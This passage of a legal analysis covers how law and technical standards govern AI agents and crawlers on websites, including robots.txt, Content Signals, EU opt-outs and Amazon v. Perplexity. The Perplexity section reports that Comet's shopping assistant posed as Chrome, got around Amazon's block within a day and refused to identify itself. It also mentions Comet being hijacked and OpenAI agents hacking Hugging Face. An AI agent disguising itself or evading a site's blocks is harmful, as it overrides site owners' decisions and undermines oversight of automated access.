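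Cloudflare also has several interests in the outcome. It employs one of the draft's two authors, keeps the list, sells the blocking and collects the payments. It also runs its own cloud browser for agents, Browser Rendering, which competes with companies whose agents it assesses. A rejected rival would have good reason to wonder whether the decision was fair, though none of this shows that Cloudflare has treated a rival unfairly.

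The case for such an intermediary is that individual sites have almost no bargaining power. Cloudflare got Apple, Google and Microsoft to join a shared arrangement on training, which a small hotel could not have done. Large publishers have welcomed its help too, and Cloudflare quotes Condé Nast chief executive Roger Lynch calling its 2025 controls "a game-changer for publishers". Owners can also change the settings or leave Cloudflare. But in eleven weeks Cloudflare announced, revised and relaunched a setting that can remove a site from Google, and an owner who missed one of those announcements could easily have chosen the wrong option.

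Anonymity is harder to protect. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) says that automated access to public information is a central value of the open internet, and that people such as journalists, researchers and watchdog groups depend on it. Some of them have good reason not to identify themselves to the sites they are investigating.

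Meunier and Major reply that signing is voluntary, that agents that want to stay anonymous should not use the protocol, and that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for suspicion. They also advise against keys that identify an individual person. But they let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests. If enough sites refuse unsigned automated traffic, signing will in practice be mandatory for agents that need those sites. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is already partly about whether a provider may decline to identify its agent.

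Some users would also lose more privacy than others. Someone who uses a popular assistant shares its signature with millions of other people, while someone who runs a personal agent with its own key is recognisable at every site that checks signatures. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest that companies explore private rate limiting, which could let a site cap a visitor's requests without identifying them.

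## Terms of service and the legal force of a notice

Terms of service are meant to create a duty to follow the hotel's rules. A signature can identify a visitor and a firewall can refuse its request, but neither creates that duty. If the terms bind a visitor, breaking them is a breach of contract, and the hotel can cancel the booking or sue. Otherwise, the terms only state what the hotel prefers. Computer-access law, which Amazon has used against Perplexity, doesn't depend on a contract.

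### Clicking "I agree" and merely visiting

Suppose the hotel adds a rule to its terms that no automated agent may pay for a room until the guest has confirmed the price. The owner links to the terms at the foot of every page, and the booking form has a box that visitors must tick to accept them.

US lawyers call terms accepted by ticking a box "clickwrap" and terms posted behind a footer link "browsewrap". A contract requires assent, and a tick is good evidence of assent even from someone who hasn't read the terms. Browsewrap relies on a statement in the terms that using the site counts as acceptance. US courts generally enforce such terms only if the visitor knew about them, or a reasonable person would have noticed them, and the visitor then did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a link on every page was not enough by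 itself, even when it was close to buttons customers had to click.

Companies that scrape websites have found it harder to claim they didn't know the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software looked up new domain names in Register.com's database every day, and each reply came with terms that restricted marketing use. Verio had never clicked to accept the terms, but it knew them and kept coming back, so the court held it to them. McCarthy writes in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that, historically, a scraper that continued after learning that a site's terms prohibited scraping was liable for breach of contract, whether or not it had logged in. A letter from the hotel to an AI company would therefore be much better evidence of notice than the footer link.

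### Meta v. Bright Data

A ruling from a federal court in California weakened that pattern. Bright Data, a large web-scraping company, had accounts on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta told it to stop scraping, it closed the accounts and kept collecting public pages without logging in. Meta sued for breach of contract. On 23 January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data.

Chen found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and read Meta's terms as applying only to "users", meaning account holders. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered anyone who visited the site, whether or not they had registered, but Meta had since removed that clause. The ruling also covered the period when Bright Data still had accounts, because it had not used them for scraping. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* explains that when Bright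 Data scraped while logged out, the ruling treated it like any visitor without an account, whom Meta's terms could not bind. Meta also argued that its ban on scraping survived the end of the contract. Chen rejected this, partly because the ban had no time limit.

Much of this depends on how Meta wrote its terms. The hotel could avoid the problem with "users" by writing "anyone who visits this website", but it would still have to prove that a visitor had agreed. McCarthy expected Meta to appeal, but Walker reports in *Bright Data v Meta 2026* that Meta dropped its remaining claim and waived its right to appeal, so no higher court will review the reasoning in this case.

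Bright Data won a second ruling that year, in a case brought by X, in which the judge raised a different objection. Proskauer, Bright Data's law firm, quotes the judge as warning that X would entrench "its own private copyright system" by controlling information that was open to all. X was trying to control posts its users had written, whereas the hotel owns at least some of its text and photographs. But a US court could still ask why the hotel was using a contract to forbid copying that copyright law might allow.

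### Whom an agent's click binds

These cases concern companies that scraped websites on their own behalf. When a guest's AI assistant ticks the box accepting the terms on a hotel's booking form, the hotel has to show who agreed to them.

US law has long accepted that software can make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two parties' programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the program's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither law specifies how to attribute an action when one company builds and runs the software and somebody else gives it a task.

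When an AI assistant makes an ordinary hotel booking, the guest is naturally the one bound by the terms. The guest asked for the room, will sleep in it, and could hardly keep the booking while rejecting its cancellation terms. The outcome is less clear if the assistant ignored an instruction, for example by accepting a non-refundable rate when the guest had asked for a flexible one. The guest never authorised that rate, but the hotel couldn't have known about the mistake.

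The case against the provider is weaker if its assistant is like a browser, since nobody thinks Google accepts a hotel's terms when a Chrome user ticks a box. A provider that chooses which sites to visit and runs the browser on its own computers looks more like a travel agent. A travel agent doesn't normally become a party to the customer's booking, but it can have duties of its own. If a provider visits the hotel's site to build a search index or gather training data, it isn't acting for a guest, so it is the only plausible party to the terms.

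This affects the argument that user-triggered fetchers needn't follow robots.txt because they act in place of the user. If that argument is right, the user may also be the one who breaks the hotel's terms. A hotel account holder who accepted terms banning agents and then sends an agent to log in may be in breach without realising it. The hotel is unlikely to sue its own guest, but it might accuse the agent's provider of causing the breach, a claim known as tortious interference with contract. Meta had brought the same kind of claim against Bright Data, and it was the one that remained after Chen's ruling.

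### What shops tell buying agents

Large online shops have started to write terms for agents that buy things:

| Text | What it demands | What ordinary software can read |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify's notice in its shops' robots.txt files, July 2025 | No "buy-for-me" agents, and no automated purchase that reaches payment without a final review | The rules that disallow checkout pages, but not the notice |
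| eBay's user agreement, February 2026 | No automated access without eBay's permission, including by buying agents and by software that orders without human review | Nothing |
| Amazon's agent policy for software used by its sellers, March 2026 | Agents must identify themselves as automated and stop if Amazon asks | Nothing |

Shopify's notice comes closest to the hotel's fourth wish, because in it Shopify objects to payment without review. But the notice is in a comment (a line that begins with "#"), which software that follows the robots.txt specification discards. A language model could easily understand the notice, but a browser agent that is buying shoes has no particular reason to open robots.txt.

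eBay's rule is stricter than it first appears. Orders without human review are only one example of the automated access it prohibits, so an agent that asks its user to confirm could still break the agreement. Amazon's policy concerns the tools that sellers use to run their businesses, not customers' shopping assistants, and regulates identity rather than payment. An agent would have to interpret each text separately to learn that a confirmed purchase might be acceptable at a Shopify shop but not on eBay.

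### Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy

Cloudflare has tried to bring contract terms and a machine-readable preference together in one file. Allen, in *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy*, describes text that owners can add to robots.txt, along with a line that states their choices. The hotel's file might begin like this, with the policy shortened:

```
# As a condition of accessing this website, you agree to ...

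User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /book
```

The three signals cover different uses. "Search" means building an index and showing links with short excerpts, but not AI summaries. "Ai-input" means giving a page to a model as it answers, including grounding, and "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning. The visitor may collect content for a use marked "yes" but not for one marked "no". If the owner leaves a signal out, the policy neither grants nor restricts permission.

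The hotel can therefore allow AI assistants and refuse training, a combination the AIPREF vocabulary can't express. Cloudflare proposed its three categories to the IETF in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), but the draft expired in April 2026. None of the signals covers whether an agent may click or pay.

The sentence about "a condition" is an attempt to form a contract. It avoids the weakness in Meta's terms because it addresses anyone who accesses the site. Placing it in robots.txt also helps, because a crawler that follows the protocol downloads that file before any other page but may never open a terms page linked in the footer. A company that has received the file every day for a year is in a somewhat similar position to Verio.

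But the promise is in a comment, which the crawler discards, and not in the line that the crawler can read. The hotel would have to show that somebody at the company knew what was in the comment. Cloudflare's publicity makes that more plausible for large AI companies than for small ones. If a guest sends a fetcher that never requests robots.txt, neither the fetcher nor the guest receives the comment. The company could also quote Cloudflare's announcement, in which Allen writes that the signals "express preferences" and that some companies might ignore them.

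The policy also claims, in capital letters, that any restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. This claim is stronger than the first because a reservation takes effect without anyone's agreement. No court appears to have ruled on either claim.

Cloudflare also serves the comments, without any signals, on the sites of free-plan customers who have no robots.txt file. The comments state that visitors agree to follow the site's signals, but these sites have none. Allen explains that Cloudflare did not want to guess its customers' preferences. This is reasonable, but a site owner who sees the legal text could easily think it already forbids training.

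### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

US copyright law offers another way to give robots.txt legal force without a contract. Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, argued that robots.txt was such a measure and that OpenAI's GPTBot had circumvented it.

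Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Goldman quotes Stein comparing robots.txt to a sign that asks visitors to "keep off the grass". The sign doesn't control access to the lawn, and a person who walks past it hasn't circumvented anything.

Ziff Davis then asked to amend its complaint to add more detail. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, found that compliance hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Stein (2025) had to assume for this decision that the unproven allegations were true, but refused the amendment in an order of 18 December because it would have made no difference (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

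The reasoning follows the wording of the statute, under which a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor needs to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A password meets that test because the page stays closed until the visitor supplies it. Robots.txt leaves the page open and has no effect unless the bot's developer chooses to make the bot obey it. Ziff Davis replied that all reputable developers do so by default, but Stein held that the file was still a request.

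The decision fits the robots.txt specification, under which the rules are not a form of access authorization. Goldman, a law professor who has followed scraping cases for years, points out that the decision interprets only one statute and leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could matter under other laws, such as trespass or computer-access law. He still expects scrapers to cite it as a reason to treat the file as legally irrelevant. Another trial court could disagree with Stein.

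For the hotel, a login page or an API that requires a token fits section 1201 much better than a line in robots.txt. A firewall that blocks GPTBot by name is a harder case, because a program can get past it by sending a different name. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, so it is a poor fit for the hotel's payment rule, where the complaint is that an agent spent a guest's money without asking.

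### The European opt-out

The same robots.txt file can have more legal force in Europe, at least for training. Article 4 of the 2019 directive requires EU countries to let people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. The copyright owner can opt out by reserving the right, and a company that wants to mine the work then needs permission or another exception.

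This opt-out matters only if AI training counts as mining. In an opinion for the EU's highest court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) takes the view that it generally does. Copying for training would then be lawful by default, which helps AI companies but means the hotel must opt out to prevent it. If training fell outside the exception, a company would normally need permission even from a website that had published no signal.

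Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta refused. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, whether or not they sign the code.

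The code's commitment concerns crawlers that gather training material, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT-User has to follow the hotel's file when a guest asks a question. The code only encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure an opt-out doesn't harm a site's place in search results. The hotel's wish to keep its place in search results therefore has weaker protection than its wish to stay out of training.

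By late 2025, website owners had many opt-out formats to choose from. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) lists several, including Content Signals, Really Simple Licensing (RSL) and the TDM Reservation Protocol. It also reports that the European Commission was consulting on a list of protocols that AI providers would have to follow. Such a list would help website owners, who can't tell in advance whether a court would accept an obscure format.

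### What counts as machine-readable

The most detailed European ruling on opt-outs came from a lawsuit over a single photograph. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a German non-profit association that built a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with descriptions. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. One was a preview of Kneschke's picture on the website of a stock photo agency, whose terms banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" from accessing the site for any purpose.

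He lost twice in Hamburg, but the courts differed on whether the agency's ban was a valid opt-out. In September 2024, the Regional Court held that an exception for scientific research covered the download. It added, without having to decide the point, that an opt-out in ordinary language could be valid because software could interpret it. On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court also accepted the research exception, but it held that the general mining exception applied too because the ban was not a valid opt-out.

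According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, the higher court required that software be able to interpret the text, not just detect it, so that an automated process leaves the protected content alone. Kneschke hadn't shown that software could do this with the agency's terms in late 2021. The terms also banned bots without mentioning text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the ban covered it.

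This is close to what Vaughan calls "actionable", except that Vaughan rules out relying on language models, while the Hamburg court asked what technology could do at the time of the download. A language model can now be used to infer, with reasonable plausibility, whether a sentence such as "no bots" applies to training. Open Future therefore doubts that a court would reach the same result on similar facts from 2025.

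LAION argued for a stricter test, under which software must be able to find, interpret and classify an opt-out without risk of error. That would suit crawlers that visit billions of pages, but it could let a company disregard a refusal that its own model had interpreted correctly. Under the Hamburg test, the hotel can't be sure its prose opt-out is valid, because that depends on how good a court thinks the available software was on the day of the download.

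Other courts have drawn the line in different places:

| Court | Date | Its view of a valid opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | Ordinary language can be enough, a remark that did not decide the case |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No single technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a public web page's policy can be enough |
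| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | Software must be able to interpret it and act on it |

Open Future notes that the Amsterdam and Danish cases did not concern AI training. The LAION case did not strictly concern it either, since the disputed copy was used to compare a picture with its caption. The higher court left open whether training a generative model counts as mining.

None of these rulings covers a clear opt-out that a company's software doesn't support. Google's parser, for example, reportedly drops Content-Signal lines. The better test of "machine-readable" is whether the company could reasonably have supported the format. If the test were whether its existing software could read the opt-out, the company could defeat the opt-out by not writing the code for it.

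Even a valid opt-out wouldn't stop a research organisation that qualifies for the research exception. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces the court's announcement in English, reports the Hamburg judges' view that the exception applied even though commercial companies could also use LAION's dataset. However, the dataset contains only links to pictures, so a company that wanted to train on the hotel's photographs would have to download them itself and would need to respect the opt-out.

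Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the court must refer any open questions of EU law to the EU Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that the judges were poised to refer the case, including the question of machine-readable opt-outs. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. A referral would delay the German ruling but would let the EU Court of Justice decide what "machine-readable" means for every member state.

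### Notices and AI answers

That court already has a case about grounding. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot answered questions using the publisher's news articles. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 is advice to the court and does not bind its judges.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) describes two ways a chatbot's answer could infringe a publisher's rights. The chatbot might have reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or the answer might reuse the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Advocate General Szpunar would hold the provider responsible, not the user, if such copying is inherent in the provider's business or the provider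 has taken no credible steps to prevent it.

The hotel can't use this right, because it belongs to press publishers. An assistant that tells a guest the hotel takes dogs is also only repeating a fact. But the opinion does address whether a website's silence counts as consent. Google argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument.

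Part of the reason, quoted in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), is that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them through robots.txt may affect how a site appears in search results. An owner who leaves the site open may only want to be found. Schrepel argues that the same fact undermines the opinion's separate claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article.

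If the judges follow Szpunar, a publisher that says nothing will generally have left its articles available for training, because Article 4 permits mining unless the owner opts out. But its silence will not count as permission for a chatbot to reproduce the articles in its answers.

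## Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a US federal appeals court has considered whether an AI company breaks anti-hacking law when its agent uses a website against the owner's wishes. Amazon had objected repeatedly in writing, so no one had to infer its position from silence. On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon would probably lose because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

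### How Comet's assistant works

Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional assistant that can click and type for the user. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, divides the system into the browser, the assistant inside it and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers.

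Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the customer's request.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a product, and send back an instruction.
4. The assistant performs that step in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon. The cycle then repeats.

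If the customer has logged in, the browser also sends Amazon a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. EFF says the password never reaches Perplexity's servers. Those servers do receive the screenshots, which could include an order history if the assistant opens that page.

Perplexity bases its defence on the fact that only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, while Amazon bases its case on the fact that Perplexity's servers choose many of the browser's actions.

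### What Amazon told Perplexity

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant operating in its store. Comet was identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that its Conditions of Use required agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then added a technical block. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around it.

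In his letter dated 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agents and "respect decisions Amazon makes regarding agentic activities". He set a deadline of 3 November, and Amazon sued the next day.

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a user-agent string that showed when its assistant was active, and said that this would let Amazon block the assistant. Perplexity therefore had an obvious commercial reason to refuse, whether or not it was justified in disguising the assistant.

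Perplexity answered that its assistant acts for the customer. It argued in court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with adverts, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from 1986 against breaking into computers, and a similar California law. The CFAA creates criminal offences, but a victim can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to prove. Perplexity must have:

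- intentionally accessed a protected computer, a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce;
- done so without authorization, or exceeded the authorization it had;
- obtained information as a result;
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Congress defined neither "access" nor "without authorization", so the outcome depended heavily on earlier rulings:

| Case | What the defendant did | Result under the CFAA |
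|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, Ninth Circuit, 2016 | Used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it | Violation, because Facebook had withdrawn its permission |
| *Van Buren v. United States*, Supreme Court, 2021 | A police officer used his valid login to look up a number plate for money | No violation, because he was entitled to use the database |
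| *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Scraped public profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop | Probably no violation, because the pages were open to everyone |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal*, California trial court, 2022 | Supplied a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users | No access by the extension when it passively collected that data |

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A person who may enter a database doesn't commit a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a public web page has no gate. hiQ still lost, because LinkedIn also sued for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

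*Power Ventures* seemed the most favorable precedent for Amazon. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's updates from several social networks, and it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Its users had agreed, but Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter and put up technical blocks. Kaba quotes the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse after a site has revoked permission.

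Amazon conceded that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites, so its claim depended on customers' password-protected accounts. Anyone can open the invented hotel's /book page without logging in, so under *hiQ* the hotel probably couldn't use the CFAA against an agent that fills in the form, even if the owner had written to the agent's provider. The owner would have a better argument if guests had to log in before booking.

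### The injunction and the appeal

MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that Amazon's complaint compared Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Perplexity until the trial.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted it on 9 March 2026. She considered the question close but thought Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity was entering accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that her order barred the shopping agent from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained.

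The order never took effect. It was due to start on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

At the hearing on 11 June, the three judges sounded sceptical of Perplexity. Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent can ever have intent.

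### The ruling that the customer accesses Amazon

Eight weeks later, the panel ruled for Perplexity and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes at length.

Smith first asked whether Perplexity's computers communicate directly with Amazon's. He found that they don't, because every request comes from the customer's browser. He based this on EFF's description of the system, which he considered the clearest.

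Smith then asked whether Perplexity accesses Amazon by using the assistant as its tool. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which he read to mean a person, including a company. On that reading, the assistant is a tool, however advanced, and can't be the one accessing a computer. In his view, the customer is the one using it. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but he held that these activities "by themselves" don't amount to entering Amazon's servers.

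The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity were breaking the law, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping it, which Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

To explain *Power Ventures*, Smith pointed out that the 2016 court spent most of its analysis on authorization and largely assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Cooley adds that the facts differed because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

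The panel didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal had removed Perplexity's authorization, because Perplexity didn't need authorization if it never accessed the computers. The case leaves open whether the CFAA allows a site to refuse an agent that the site's customer has let in.

### How well the reasoning holds up

Calling the assistant a tool does little to settle who is accessing Amazon's site. A training crawler is also a tool, yet the company running it clearly accesses the sites it crawls. The answer depends on who is using the tool, which is difficult to decide here because both the customer and Perplexity are involved.

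The path of the data also can't settle by itself who accessed a computer. Suppose a criminal secretly takes control of somebody's computer and uses it to log in to that person's bank. The criminal's own machine may never contact the bank, but a court would surely find that the criminal had accessed the bank's computers. Comet is different because the customer chose the browser and gave it a task. The customer's direction therefore seems to matter at least as much as the data's path.

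Amazon disputed this point when it asked for a rehearing. According to MediaPost, Amazon argued that a customer may say only "order paper towels", and that Perplexity's systems then choose Amazon, present the customer's stored credentials and click through the secured pages. On this account, the customer did not choose to visit Amazon.

This objection is good for vague requests but weaker when a customer names Amazon. Even in the paper towels example, the customer has logged in to Amazon through Comet and asked for a purchase that requires a shop. The panel left such cases open because, as the law firm Shumaker notes, it declined to decide whether different evidence could show enough control for Perplexity itself to "gain entry".

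The ruling on California's law is less convincing. That law defines "access" to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, and covers a person who causes someone else to gain access. Perplexity's servers choose a click, and the click makes the browser send data to Amazon, which sounds a lot like causing input. Smith accepted that the definition is broader but said the focus is still on "the person accessing or causing the access". That doesn't explain why a customer who starts the task and a company that chooses the steps couldn't both be causes.

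### Harm and the public interest

To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that a later award of money couldn't repair. It first argued that Comet made shopping worse. Kaba's letter says that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The panel considered this harm abstract and reasoned that customers who choose to use an assistant would blame the assistant for a poor purchase.

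Amazon's second argument concerned security. The letter cites press reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data or trick it into visiting phishing sites. These are serious weaknesses, but the panel found limited evidence that Comet would create security risks for Amazon. Bristows, a British law firm, wonders whether the judges would have taken a different view if the hearing had come after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack might have made the general danger more vivid, but Amazon would still have needed evidence about Comet.

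The panel also found that the public interest favoured Perplexity, because a ban would reduce shoppers' choice and hold back a new technology for no good reason. This finding depends partly on the earlier one, since the public has little interest in a ban on conduct that is probably lawful. The finding doesn't establish that shopping agents are good for the public overall.

### What the civil liberties groups argued

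The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, focused more on journalists and researchers than on shoppers. It argued that a service acting at a user's request, on information the user is allowed to see, "stands in the user's shoes". It described one project in which volunteers used a special browser that shared what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Under Amazon's reading of the law, a platform could threaten such a project with criminal liability just by sending a letter.

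The brief supports this with a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them over their findings or data. This shows that legal threats can stop research, but not that the CFAA in particular was the cause.

EFF's brief emphasised competition. A comparison tool might send Amazon's customers to another shop, and companies have used the CFAA against such tools for decades. EFF also warned that a site that can veto browsing tools could forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020, for example, Facebook threatened the developers of a browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked.

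*BrandTotal* suggests that a court could protect a passive research tool without protecting an agent that buys things. But that distinction would also leave some research unprotected. The ACLU describes researchers who planned to create test profiles and apply for jobs to find out whether hiring sites discriminated. The CFAA has no exception for work in the public interest, so a reading broad enough to apply to Comet could well have applied to these researchers.

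The groups make a stronger case against using this criminal law than against giving sites any say over agents. A shop can have good reasons to object to software that buys from it in bulk or makes frequent mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the ruling a win for "user control", which is fair, but controlling a browser doesn't give a customer control over Amazon's store.

### Amazon's request for a rehearing

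On 18 August, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. Besides making the paper towels argument, it said the panel had used the wrong standard to review Chesney's order. An appeals court is supposed to defer to a trial judge's view of the evidence unless that view is illogical, implausible or unsupported. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reports Amazon's fear that a flawed ruling could "occupy the field" because there are so few other rulings.

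The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group as saying that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions. The group also argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant.

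On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that this left the August ruling in place. The refusal doesn't mean the other judges agreed with the panel.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly right. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but Goldman, in comments on the same post, warns of an "undefined and currently invisible line" past which the provider becomes legally responsible. Goldman expects inconsistent results and high legal costs. A clear rule would have been more useful to both sides, but a panel reviewing a preliminary order about one product was poorly placed to write it.

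### Agents that work differently

Suppose the hotel has added guest accounts and told every AI provider to keep its agents out of them. The ruling suggests different answers for different agents:

| What the agent does | What contacts the hotel's server | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the guest's computer and logs in to the hotel's site at the guest's request | The guest's browser | The guest accesses the site, as with Comet |
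| Runs on the guest's computer, but chooses the hotel itself after a request for "somewhere quiet" | The guest's browser | Less certain, because the provider has more control |
| Runs in a browser on the provider's computers and logs in for the guest | The provider's computers | Riskier for the provider, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| Fetches /rooms from the provider's computers without logging in | The provider's computers | Probably no violation, because the page is public |

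The difference between the first and third agents could determine whether the provider faces a claim under a hacking law, though the guest may hardly notice it because both agents book the same room with the same account. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

That advice could make agents harder for websites to recognise, because an agent running on the guest's laptop doesn't connect from the provider's network addresses. The ruling doesn't require such an agent to identify itself.

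### Customers, contracts and other courts

If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may be able to take action against the customer. In a footnote, the panel wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published before the appeal ruling, notes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users, not to companies such as Perplexity. Amazon could therefore close a customer's account or, in theory, sue the customer for breach of contract.

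Criminal liability for customers seems unlikely. They have valid logins, and *Van Buren* suggests that breaking a site's terms doesn't turn permitted access into hacking. The panel's concern about exposing customers to prosecution also supports this view. The outcome is less clear if Amazon tells a particular customer to stay out and that customer keeps sending an agent.

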